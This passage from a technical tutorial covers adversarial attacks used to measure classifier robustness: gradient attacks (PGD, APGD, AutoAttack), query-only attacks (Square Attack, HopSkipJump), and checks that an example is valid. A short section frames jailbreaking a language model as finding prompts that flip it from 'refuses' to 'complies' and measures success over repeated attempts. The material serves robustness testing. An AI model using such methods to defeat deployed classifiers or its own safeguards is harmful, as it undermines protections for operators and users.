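The formula is exact if the loss is linear. The best L∞ perturbation then changes every coordinate by the full ε, as with a flat boundary, and raises the loss by ε times the L1 norm of the gradient g. Because an image has thousands of pixels, many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the loss. For the Euclidean norm, the best single step is ε·g/‖g‖.

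This method fooled one network on 89.4% of the perturbed inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. But a single step can't change direction if the loss curves. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) tested the method on an image classifier at radii from 1 to 40, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 255. As the radius grew, attacks with many small steps soon succeeded 100% of the time, while the one-step attack's success rate fell at large radii. A larger ball contains every smaller one, so the adversarial examples found at smaller radii were still inside it, and the single step had overshot them.

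### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many shorter steps and pulls the point back whenever it leaves the ball:

1. Start at x or at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current point and move by α·sign(g) for L∞, or by α·g/‖g‖ for L2, where α is the step size.
3. Project the result onto the ball. For L∞, this means clipping each coordinate to within ε of its original value. For L2, it means shortening the perturbation to length ε if it is longer. Pixels must also stay in their allowed range.
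4. Repeat for a set number of iterations and save any point with a new label.

In the three-class example, the logits are A = 0, B = x1 − 2 and C = 4·x2 − 4, and the distance from the origin to the boundary is 1. Suppose PGD starts at the origin and uses the L∞ norm, a radius of 1.5 and steps of 0.5. The cross-entropy gradient there is about (0.12, 0.06), and its sign stays (1, 1) along the way. PGD therefore moves through (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1) to (1.5, 1.5), where C's logit is 2 and the label changes. A fourth step would reach (2, 2), and the projection would return it to (1.5, 1.5).

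Random starts matter because the loss has many local maxima. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at distinct points, in nearly perpendicular directions, but their final losses were almost equal. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima, but acknowledged that isolated ones could exist. Later results with other losses show that PGD on cross-entropy can miss nearly every adversarial example on some models.

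### Letting the attack set its own step size

PGD's result depends on the step size α, and the best value differs between models. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed Auto-PGD (APGD), for which the tester chooses only the number of iterations. It works as follows:

- The first step size is 2ε, enough to cross the whole ball.
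- Each move adds 75% of the new projected step to 25% of the previous move. This carry-over, called momentum, damps sudden turns.
- At set checkpoints, APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss. It also halves the step size if it left it alone at the last checkpoint and the best loss hasn't improved since.
- After halving, it continues from the point with the highest loss so far.

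With 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The search explores the ball during the long first stretch and refines the best point during the shorter later ones.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained to resist L∞ attacks. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy as the loss and on 37 with the margin. But the gain was small. With cross-entropy, robust accuracy averaged 54.0% under APGD and 54.8% under the PGD version that was most often the best of the six. Changing APGD's loss from cross-entropy to the difference-of-logits ratio, described below, lowered the average to 48.5%.

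### Why the loss matters

The gradient of the cross-entropy is the sum, over all classes i other than the original class y, of

pᵢ · (∇zᵢ − ∇z_y),

where pᵢ is the probability of class i and zᵢ is its logit. If the classifier is very confident, every pᵢ in this sum is close to zero. An L∞ attack uses only the sign of each coordinate, so a tiny gradient does no harm, but a gradient that the computer rounds to zero gives no direction at all.

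Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 model by dividing its logits by 10, 100 and 1,000. At the original scale, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits alone made PGD much more effective. On another model, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.5%, while five runs with the difference-of-logits ratio reduced it to 0.5%.

The margin loss is the largest logit among the other classes minus the original class's logit, which is the margin with its sign reversed. It doesn't saturate as the classifier becomes more confident, but its size depends on the scale of the logits. The difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) removes that dependence in the same way as ALMA, by dividing the margin loss by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. At the origin of the three-class example, the DLR loss is −2/4 = −0.5.

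Each loss sends an L∞ attack from the origin in a different direction. At radius 1.5, the attacks end here:

| Loss | Sign of the gradient | End point | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (+, +) | (1.5, 1.5) | C |
| Cross-entropy, logits multiplied by 100 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | A |
| Margin loss | (+, 0) | (1.5, 0) | A |
| DLR | (+, −) | (1.5, −1.5) | A |
| Margin loss aimed at C | (0, +) | (0, 1.5) | C |

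The second row assumes 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds B's probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰ to zero. The margin loss doesn't depend on C's logit because B is the runner-up. DLR does worse because lowering the third-largest logit increases the ratio, so the attack moves directly away from the nearest class.

Cross-entropy does better in this example because its gradient includes every class, but on real networks saturation often outweighs that advantage. Across all the PGD versions and APGD, Croce and Hein found that attacks using the margin loss left some models with up to 21 percentage points more accuracy than attacks using DLR, and never did better by more than 5 points. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared two implementations of APGD on ImageNet, scoring each attack by how close its distances came to the smallest found by any attack, with 100% for a perfect match. For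 L∞, the implementation with cross-entropy scored 39% and the one with DLR scored 97%. They did not test whether the loss alone caused the gap.

Targeting one class at a time avoids the problem with C but requires more runs. Croce and Hein found that nine targeted runs with DLR beat five untargeted restarts in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet. On MNIST, the untargeted runs usually did better.

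### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which has no settings to tune. It runs them in this order:

1. APGD with cross-entropy, untargeted, for 100 iterations.
2. APGD with a targeted form of DLR, for 100 iterations against each of nine classes.
3. FAB, the minimum-norm attack described above, against each of nine classes.
4. Square Attack, a random search without gradients, for 5,000 queries.

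AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence and doesn't pass an input on to the next attack once one has broken it. For all but one of 49 published models, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 of them the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More?*, measured what each part adds. The table gives results at L∞ radius 8/255 for two CIFAR-10 models, one adversarially trained and one that masks its gradients. Query counts are averages per input.

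| Attacks run so far | Success, adversarially trained | Queries | Success, masked gradients | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 64.3% | 142 |
| + APGD, targeted DLR | 32.2% | 1,440 | 75.6% | 629 |
| + FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 75.6% | 1,267 |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.5% | 1,818 |

Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two APGD stages unless the tester suspects gradient masking. This saves most of the queries, but they tested it on only four CIFAR-10 models. On all nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested, Square Attack gave the lowest robust accuracy of the four attacks or tied for the lowest. A tester who doesn't know the model well should therefore run the full sequence.

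### From a success to a distance

AutoAttack gives one answer per input, namely whether it found a label change within ε. To get a distance from it or any other fixed-radius attack, a tester can do the following:

1. Attack at some starting radius. After a success, halve the radius, and after a failure, double it, until there has been at least one of each.
2. Repeatedly attack at the midpoint between the failed radius and the successful one, replacing whichever of them had the same outcome.
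3. For every success, measure the actual perturbation ‖x′ − x‖ and keep the smallest.
4. Bisect along the straight segment from the best witness back to x.

Cinà and colleagues search over radii in this way, with ten attacks per input and 2,000 queries in total, or about 100 iterations at each radius. For L∞, they start at 1/255. If the attack fails at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 and succeeds at 16/255, the five remaining attacks narrow the gap between the largest failed radius and the smallest successful one from 8/255 to a quarter of 1/255.

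Measuring the perturbation matters because an adversarial example can lie well inside the ball. The attack may also change the label early in a run and then move to a point with a higher loss. Many implementations return only the last point, so Cinà and colleagues track every query and save the closest adversarial example.

The last stage looks at the points x + t·(x′ − x) for t between 0 and 1. The label is the original one at t = 0 and a different one at t = 1. The tester classifies the midpoint and keeps the half whose ends still have different labels, one of them being the original. Each step takes one forward pass and halves the interval. If the witness is at distance D and the tester wants precision τ, the number of steps is

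k = ⌈log₂(D/τ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For D = 1.5 and τ = 0.001, D/τ is 1,500, which lies between 2¹⁰ and 2¹¹, so 11 steps are enough. The end with the new label is the improved witness. From (1.5, 1.5) in the three-class example, the search tests (0.75, 0.75), which has label A, then (1.125, 1.125), which has label C, and closes in on (1, 1). In L∞, this gives the true distance of 1.

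For FAB, Croce and Hein use the logits to guess where the line from x to x′ crosses the decision boundary, instead of halving the interval. If the original class's logit is 2 higher than the new class's at x and 1 lower at x′, the guess is two thirds of the way from x to x′. After each guess, they update the interval and guess again.

The formula for k also holds for bisection over radii, with D as the width of the starting interval, but each step requires a full attack. Eleven steps with a 100-iteration attack take about 2,200 queries, compared with 11 forward passes along the segment. Trying a few radii to find new directions and bisecting along the segment for precision takes less computation. The segment search can't find a new direction, and it may miss the nearest crossing if the line crosses the boundary several times.

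### When bisection over radii misleads

Bisection assumes that if an attack fails at one radius, it would also fail at every smaller one. If no adversarial example exists within a radius, none exists within any smaller radius, but an attack can fail at one radius and still succeed at a smaller one.

Suppose that, along the direction of a one-step attack, the label differs from the original between distances 1 and 1.3 and again beyond 2.5. The attack always moves the full radius, so it succeeds at 1.2 and 3 but fails at 1.5. Bisection between 0 and 3 first tests 1.5, discards everything below it after the failure, and ends at 2.5, although the true distance to the boundary is at most 1.

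An attack can also mislead the search by failing consistently. In the three-class example, PGD with the margin loss and radius 1.5 starts at the origin, where the gradient is (1, 0). It moves along x1 and stops at (1.5, 0), where the logits are

A = 0, B = −0.5, C = −4.

The label is still A, so the attack has failed, although (0, 1.01) lies within the radius and has label C. More iterations don't help because the gradient never points towards C. The attack succeeds only at radii above 2, where it can reach B, so the search over radii goes like this:

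| Radius | End point | Label | Next interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | A | – |
| 2 | (2, 0) | A | – |
| 4 | (4, 0) | B | 2 to 4 |
| 3 | (3, 0) | B | 2 to 3 |
| 2.5 | (2.5, 0) | B | 2 to 2.5 |

The search converges to 2, twice the true distance. Bisecting along the segment from (2.5, 0) to the origin also gives 2. The upper bound is valid, but the lower end of the interval does not establish a lower bound on the distance, however narrow the interval becomes.

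If a verifier replaced the attack, the lower end of the interval would be a proven bound. Carlini and colleagues bisected this way with Reluplex, which either finds an adversarial example within the radius or proves that there is none. They started from the distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack and stopped when the interval was narrower than 0.001. Bisecting with PGD also produces an interval, but PGD can miss adversarial examples that exist, so a tester should report only the upper end as a bound.

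A run aimed at C would have succeeded at radius 1.5 and led to the right answer. An untargeted run would have done the same if it had started from a random point where C is already the runner-up, and such points cover a third of the square. It also helps to try a few radii below a failed one instead of discarding them all. However, restarts at every radius can use up the query budget. APGD makes five random starts by default in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, but only one in the original code. Cinà and colleagues found that the Toolbox version ran out of queries before it reached the smaller radii, and its L1 score on CIFAR-10 was 26%, against 91% for the original.

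### Adapting the radius within one run

APGD-min, by Scionis and colleagues, avoids repeated attacks by changing the radius during a single run. It keeps APGD's projected steps and makes these changes:

- The radius starts at the flat-boundary estimate, then shrinks after successes and grows after failures, much as in FMN.
- The step size grows and shrinks in proportion to the radius.
- At checkpoints, the attack halves the step size and returns to the best adversarial example, where APGD would return to the point with the highest loss.

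Adapting the radius doesn't correct a bad direction. With the margin loss, APGD-min would also move towards B in the three-class example and end near 2. Scionis and colleagues run APGD-min with both cross-entropy and DLR. When they divided 12,000 queries among their attacks for L∞, they gave 3,200 to the cross-entropy version and 4,300 to the DLR version, so each version found perturbations that the other missed.

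Scionis and colleagues had to run AutoAttack at ten radii per model and interpolate between the results to compare it with their combined attacks. Over the whole range of radii, their 12,000-query combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 test models for L1, on 12 for L2 and on 10 for L∞. AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries per input at a single radius. A minimum-norm attack is therefore usually the better starting point for finding a distance. However, Cinà and colleagues found that APGD with a search over radii ranked among the best attacks for L1, L2 and L∞. On ImageNet in L1, it scored slightly higher than PDPGD but took three times as long.

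### When a fixed radius is the better question

Some robustness requirements specify a radius, for example that no change of up to 8/255 per pixel may alter the predicted label. One adversarial example within that radius shows that the model fails the requirement, so the exact distance to the decision boundary isn't needed. The attack can stop at its first success and use the remaining queries on other inputs.

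Adversarial training also needs a fixed radius. Mądry and colleagues train a network to minimise its average loss at the point of highest loss within ε of each training image. Each training step therefore requires finding a point with a high loss within ε, and the nearest point where the predicted label changes may have a much lower loss.

A classifier with random components can give the same input different labels on different runs. Croce and Hein left FAB out of their tests on such models because its adversarial examples lie so close to the boundary that a small random variation can undo the label change. A fixed-radius attack can use the whole ball to move farther past the boundary. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step to reduce the noise, and cross-entropy did slightly better than DLR on these models.

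## Searching without gradients

Some online services keep the model's weights private and return only a label, or a label with scores. Other models, such as decision trees, have no useful gradient even when the tester has a complete copy. The attacks below need only forward passes.

### Random search on the scores

Square Attack, the last of the four attacks in AutoAttack, looks for a label change within a fixed radius ε by trial and error. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, compute the margin from the model's scores and keep any change that lowers it. The L∞ version works as follows:

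1. Change every pixel by +ε or −ε, in vertical stripes one pixel wide with random signs.
2. Pick a square at a random position. In each colour channel, set the change for the whole square to +ε or −ε at random.
3. Clip the pixels to the allowed range and compute the margin, which takes one forward pass.
4. Keep the new image if the margin fell. Otherwise return to the old one.
5. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

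With 10,000 queries and an image 224 pixels wide, the squares shrink from 50 pixels across to 3.

In the three-class example, a "square" is a single coordinate. At radius 1.5, PGD with the margin loss got stuck at (1.5, 0) because the gradient never pointed towards C. Random search visits only the corners (±1.5, ±1.5). From any corner, setting x2 to +1.5 raises C's logit to 2 and changes the label, so a few tries are enough to find an adversarial example.

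Squares suit image networks because the networks' first layers apply small square filters, and a compact patch completely fills more of these filters than scattered pixels do. On one ImageNet network, Square Attack needed 73 queries on average, compared with 339 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels. Across three ImageNet networks with ε = 0.05, Square Attack failed on at most 0.3% of images.

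Nearly every pixel moves by the full ε, so a successful attack gives a bound close to ε. The tester can tighten this bound as with any other fixed-radius attack.

### Starting on the far side of the boundary

If the model returns only labels, a search that starts at x gets no feedback until the label changes. Label-only attacks therefore start from an input that already has another label, however far away, and move it towards x. The starting input is a witness, so the tester has a valid upper bound from the first step and can stop at any time, keeping the closest witness found so far. By contrast, Square Attack gives no bound if it runs out of queries before its first success.

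Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from random noise that the model labels differently from x. Each step has two parts:

1. Move a short way in a random direction, then adjust the point so that its distance from x stays the same.
2. If the label is still different from the original, move slightly towards x and check again.

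The attack discards any move that brings back the original label. It also adjusts its step sizes as it goes. Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways moves should keep the new label, so a much lower share means the steps are too long. The search has converged when it can no longer move towards x.

### Estimating the boundary's normal

The Boundary Attack learns little from a rejected move. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the rejections as well, to estimate which way the boundary faces. Their attack, HopSkipJump, repeats these steps:

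1. Bisect between the current point and x, and keep the end with the new label. Call it z.
2. Estimate the boundary's normal at z from random label queries.
3. Step from z along the estimated normal, into the region with the new label. In round t, the first step length to try is ‖z − x‖/√t, and the attack halves it until the label is new.

The estimate in step 2 is

n = (1/B) · Σ φ(z + δ·u_b) · u_b,

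where the sum runs over B random directions u_b of length 1, and δ is a small distance. The function φ is +1 if the label differs from the original one and −1 if it is the same. Directions that keep the new label count as they are, and the others count in reverse. The components along the boundary tend to cancel, while those across it add up.

Bisection stops slightly inside the new region, so more than half of the φ values tend to be +1. HopSkipJump corrects for this by subtracting the average φ from each value and dividing by B − 1 instead of B. It uses 100·√t directions in round t, so the estimates become more accurate as the search goes on. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that, for a smooth boundary, the direction of the expected estimate approaches the true normal as δ shrinks.

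Suppose the search in the three-class example starts at (3, 3), which has label C and lies 4.24 from the origin. Bisection brings it to (1, 1), at distance 1.41. Near that point the label is C above the line x2 = 1 and A below it. Four directions give these results:

| Direction | Label | φ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | C | +1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | C | +1 | (−0.8, 0.6) |
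| (0.8, −0.6) | A | −1 | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | A | −1 | (0.6, 0.8) |

Their average is (−0.1, 0.7), which is about 8 degrees from the true normal, (0, 1). A step of length 1.41 in that direction leads to (0.8, 2.4). This point is farther from the origin, but the line from there back to the origin now crosses the boundary at (0.33, 1), at a distance of 1.05, compared with the true distance of 1.

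If the search had started at (2.5, 0), which has label B, it would have moved to (2, 0) and stayed there, because the perturbation is already perpendicular to B's boundary. In *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance*, Xu (2023) found the same weakness on real images. HopSkipJump with a random start missed the best known distance for more than half of them. Xu fixed this by starting from one image of every class, running a few rounds from each, and repeatedly dropping the classes with the largest distances. This reached the best distance on almost all images.

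### What a query buys

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright measured the median Euclidean distance after different numbers of queries:

| Model | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 network | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet network | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet network | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

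All these numbers are valid bounds, but the early ones are very loose. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's bound was still falling after 25,000 queries.

Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack to convergence and compared it with gradient attacks on the same ImageNet ResNet-50. The distances below are relative to DeepFool's median.

| Attack | Median distance | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
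| DeepFool | 1.00 | 7 | 37 |
| Boundary Attack | 1.15 | 1,200,000 | 0 |
| Carlini–Wagner, default settings | 1.71 | 16,000 | 16,000 |

Using only labels, the search came within about 15% of DeepFool but used about 27,000 times as many passes. In 2019, Google's image-recognition service accepted 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, 1.2 million queries would take 11 hours, and HopSkipJump's 20,000 would take 11 minutes.

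More recent attacks need fewer queries. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, treat the distance to the first label change along a ray as a function of the ray's direction. Their attack, ARS-OPT, minimises this function using momentum. One variant draws its random directions from a coarser pixel grid. Another, PARS-OPT, also uses gradients from substitute networks that the tester can inspect. The table gives mean Euclidean distances on another ImageNet network:

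| Attack | 2,000 queries | 4,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 26.31 | 11.65 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 24.24 | 9.30 |
| ARS-OPT, coarser grid | 25.02 | 10.38 | 3.92 |
| PARS-OPT, two substitutes | 9.91 | 4.41 | 3.05 |

Momentum alone helps little here. Most of the gain comes from choosing better directions to try. With two substitute models, 4,000 queries give a much tighter bound than HopSkipJump gets from 10,000.

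For L∞ distance, *RayS* (2020) searches only directions in which every pixel changes by the same amount, up or down. It starts with all pixels going up, then reverses the direction of change in one half of the image, then the other, then in progressively smaller blocks. It keeps a reversal only if the boundary is closer in the new direction. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from a pattern computed from the image's frequencies, which takes no queries. This attack improves on earlier ones most when few queries are allowed.

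### Decision trees

A decision tree compares one coordinate at a time with a threshold, and the results determine which leaf gives the output. The output is constant except for jumps where a coordinate crosses a threshold, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

For a single decision tree, the distance d from an input x to the decision boundary can be computed exactly, without an attack. Each leaf covers a box of inputs. In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compute the distance from x to every box with a different label and take the smallest. Suppose a tree outputs C if x2 > 1, otherwise B if x1 > 2, and otherwise A. The origin is labelled A, and it is at distance 1 from C's box and 2 from B's, so d = 1. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

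Random forests and gradient-boosted trees add up the outputs of many trees. The number of possible leaf combinations can grow exponentially with the number of trees, and finding the exact distance is NP-complete. Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared exact L∞ distances with the bounds from a label-only attack on gradient-boosted models, with all features scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

| Data | Attack's mean bound | Mean exact distance | Time per exact answer |
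|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.221 | 0.210 | 0.012 s |
| Diabetes | 0.064 | 0.049 | 0.061 s |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.152 | 0.057 | 23 s |
| Web spam | 0.027 | 0.00076 | 47 s |

The attack's bound is nearly exact for the breast-cancer model and more than 35 times too large for the web-spam model. HopSkipJump's bound can also be loose on trees. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) reports a comparison in which HopSkipJump's perturbations were 8.36 times the exact minimum. The paper proposes an attack that moves between neighbouring combinations of leaves, so each move crosses a threshold and the search doesn't stall where the model's output is constant. A tester who has access to the trees should use an exact solver if it finishes in time, and otherwise an attack designed for trees.

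If the tester can only query the model, an attack's step size matters. ZOO, a score-based attack, estimates gradients from tiny changes to the input, which usually cross none of a tree model's thresholds. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tested tree models for detecting phishing and network intrusions. ZOO barely fooled a model built with XGBoost, a gradient-boosting library, while Square Attack, which makes full-size jumps, was highly effective. HopSkipJump also works without a smooth boundary. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright ran it on a random forest that first turned each MNIST pixel black or white. It reached a median Euclidean distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack was still at 5 after 25,000.

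### Text and language models

For text, the natural distance is the number of edits, such as replaced words. This is a whole number, so if any allowed set of edits changes the label, there is a smallest number of edits that does. Bisection along a segment doesn't work because there is no sentence halfway between two others. Instead, a tester can undo a witness's edits one at a time and keep each reversal that preserves the new label. If a witness changes three words and one change is unnecessary, the upper bound drops from 3 to 2. The true distance could still be 1, because a different single edit might be enough to change the label.

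Small edit distances also allow an exhaustive search. If a sentence has 20 words and the rules allow 50 substitutes for each, there are 1,000 ways to replace one word, 475,000 ways to replace two and 142.5 million ways to replace three. If all 1,000 single replacements keep the label, the tester has proved that d ≥ 2.

A large language model returns text, so the tester first needs a rule that sorts answers into classes, such as "refuses" and "complies". The model and the rule together form a classifier, and one prompt that draws out a forbidden answer proves that such prompts exist. Testers usually report how success varies with the number of attempts instead of a distance, because a successful prompt may share almost no words with the original request, and the number of edits between them then means little. The number of attempts has a large effect. If each attempt independently succeeds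 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%.

### When to add a gradient-free attack

Even when gradients are available, Square Attack can find label changes that a gradient attack misses. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against L∞ attacks, but they measured the perturbations by Euclidean length. At radius 2, PGD with 100 restarts left the network with 59.8% accuracy, compared with 16.7% after a single run of Square Attack.

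Square Attack is therefore worth running alongside a gradient attack if the model has an unfamiliar defence, if it has steps that block gradients, such as rounding the input, or if the gradient attack's results vary widely between restarts. On a well-understood model it may add nothing, as in the test by Melis and colleagues, so a tester can save queries by first trying it on a sample of the inputs that the gradient attack failed to break.

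When the goal is to bound the distance to the boundary, HopSkipJump can start from the closest adversarial example that the gradient attack found. This may lead back to the same part of the boundary, so some runs should start from images of other classes.

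## Checking that the example found is valid

An attack usually works on decimal numbers in memory, and sometimes on its own copy of the model. The result is a witness for the real classifier only if the real classifier also changes its label. The safest procedure is to save the changed input in the format the classifier receives, load it again, and make every check on the loaded version:

1. Run the model on the original input and see that it gives the expected label.
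2. Check that the changed input lies in the allowed domain.
3. Compute the size of the perturbation from the two stored inputs.
4. Run the model on the changed input and see that the label still differs after rounding.
5. Make sure that these runs use the deployed model, in inference mode.

Running the classifier on the original input catches mistakes in data preparation. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) lists three ways common image models rescale a pixel level i between 0 and 255: i/255 − 0.5, 2i/255 − 1, and i minus the average level. A model that receives images on the wrong scale may misclassify the original, and a label change is then not evidence about the deployed system. If the data is prepared correctly and the model still misclassifies the original, a label change still bounds d(x), but the input already counts as an error in robust accuracy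 before any attack.

For images, each pixel value must usually stay within the allowed range and be one of the whole-number levels. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023) state these two constraints separately in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, and note that the minimal distance without them is a lower bound on the distance with them. An example that breaks them therefore gives no upper bound on the constrained distance.

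### Rounding to whole levels

An 8-bit image stores each colour value in steps of 1/255, so rounding can move a value by up to half a step. Rounding is most likely to undo the label change in minimum-norm attacks, because they stop just past the boundary. In the three-class example, with logits A = 0, B = x1 − 2 and C = 4·x2 − 4, suppose coordinates must be multiples of 0.25. The adversarial example (0, 1.01) rounds to (0, 1), where A and C tie and the label is A again. The nearest allowed point with another label is (0, 1.25), so the distance on this grid is 1.25 instead of 1.

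On large images, rounding can erase a perturbation. SuperDeepFool's median perturbation on the normally trained ImageNet network had a Euclidean size of 0.09. If a perturbation of that size is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a colour image 224 pixels square, each value changes by about 0.06 of a level, and rounding restores the original image. A perturbation of the same size made of whole levels can change at most 526 values.

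Bu and colleagues ran 20 attack and verification tools with their default settings and counted successes before and after rounding. Fourteen of the tools lost some. These are five of the results:

| Tool | Data | Before rounding | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | ImageNet | 100% | 10% |
| DeepFool | ImageNet | 100% | 23% |
| Boundary Attack | ImageNet | 100% | 28% |
| MIPVerify, a verifier | MNIST | 42% | 0% |
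| Fast gradient sign method | MNIST | 98.61% | 98.58% |

The table shows that a verifier's counterexamples need the same check as an attack's, but it doesn't rank the tools, because the models and tasks differ. The fast gradient sign method lost almost no examples to rounding because it moves pixels a long way, and *Walking on the Edge* (2019) likewise reports that rounding hardly matters when perturbations are large. The few losses occurred because the radius of 0.3 equals 76.5 pixel levels, which isn't a whole number, and they disappeared when Bu and colleagues used 76/255.

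The Carlini–Wagner attack can do better than the 10% figure. Carlini and Wagner round each pixel value to the nearest level and, if that makes the result worse, search nearby images by changing one pixel value at a time. They count only attacks that still succeed after rounding. A simpler precaution is to round every candidate before the model classifies it, including the midpoints when bisecting along a segment, so that the search keeps only images that can exist as files.

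### Computing the size in every norm

The measured size of a perturbation depends on the pixel scale. A change of 8 levels measures 0.031 if pixels run from 0 to 1, 0.063 if they run from −1 to 1, and 8 if the model only subtracts an average. Any bound should therefore include its scale.

The distance can be checked exactly when pixel values are whole levels from 0 to 255. For a Euclidean radius of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, the squared differences in levels may add up to at most (0.3 · 255)² = 5,852.25. Their sum is a whole number, so an example passes if the sum is 5,852 or less, and the check needs no square root, which might have to be rounded. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) compares squared distances in exact arithmetic for this reason. In one set of attacks, Murray also made the search radius 0.001% smaller than the permitted radius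 so that rounding during projection could not push a result beyond the limit.

One stored witness gives a bound in every norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 values. If an attack changes all of them by 8/255, the sizes are

- L∞: 8/255 ≈ 0.031
- L2: √3,072 · 8/255 ≈ 1.74
- L1: 3,072 · 8/255 ≈ 96.4
- L0: 3,072 changed values.

The L2 and L1 bounds can be very loose. If the label depended on only one of the 3,072 values, changing that value alone would be enough. The change would then have a size of 0.031 in both norms, which is 55 times smaller in L2 and 3,072 times smaller in L1.

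Suppose another attack on the same image changes a single value from 0 to 1. This change has size 1 in all four norms. That improves the L0, L1 and L2 bounds, but in L∞ the change is about 32 times as large as the first witness's. A tester should keep the smallest size in each norm, even if the sizes come from different witnesses.

If only the L∞ bound of 8/255 was saved, and not the image, 1.74 is still a valid L2 bound, because changing 3,072 values by at most 8/255 each gives an L2 norm of at most 1.74. If the image was saved, computing its L2 distance directly may give a smaller bound, since attacks often leave some values unchanged or clip them at black or white.

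### Running the deployed model

Many networks compute differently in training mode than in inference mode. In training mode, dropout switches off random units, and batch normalisation rescales each image using the other images in the same batch. Inference mode turns off dropout and rescales with fixed statistics. An example found in training mode may therefore fail in the deployed system, or work only when batched with certain other images.

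A network's output can also depend on the software and hardware it runs on, because computers store most numbers in floating point, with a limited number of digits, and round after each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives two examples. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 because rounding removes the 1, while double precision gives 1. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can give 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues used such differences to build networks that behave normally in most environments but swap their labels in one. Attacking a copy of such a network on a laptop would reveal little about the deployed version.

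Even on the same machine, a classifier can label the same input differently from one run to the next, because graphics processors add numbers in parallel and the order of addition can vary. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, evaluated a linear classifier 1,000 times on the same input, which lay exactly on the boundary, where the score should be 0. The scores varied by up to about 0.9 billionths in either direction, so a label can flip without any perturbation, sometimes only once in a thousand runs. About 2.4 billionths away from the boundary, no order of addition that they tried changed the label. A tester can avoid this problem by moving the witness slightly farther past the boundary, which loosens the bound by a negligible amount.

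### What a label change means for a randomised model

Some defences add random noise. Suppose a model with such a defence labels the original image "cat" in 97% of runs and "dog" in 3%. A single "dog" label for the changed image doesn't show that the change had any effect, because the original sometimes gets that label too.

A randomized classifier's label is usually defined as its most probable class. The label has changed if a different class is most probable at x′, which the tester estimates from repeated runs. If 70 of 100 independent runs on the changed image give "dog", that is strong evidence of a change, because 70 or more would occur at most 0.004% of the time if the true probability of "dog" were one half or less. Since this is statistical evidence and not a proof, the tester should report the number of runs. These runs should be separate from those used in the search, because an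 attack that tries many candidates will find some that got "dog" by luck.

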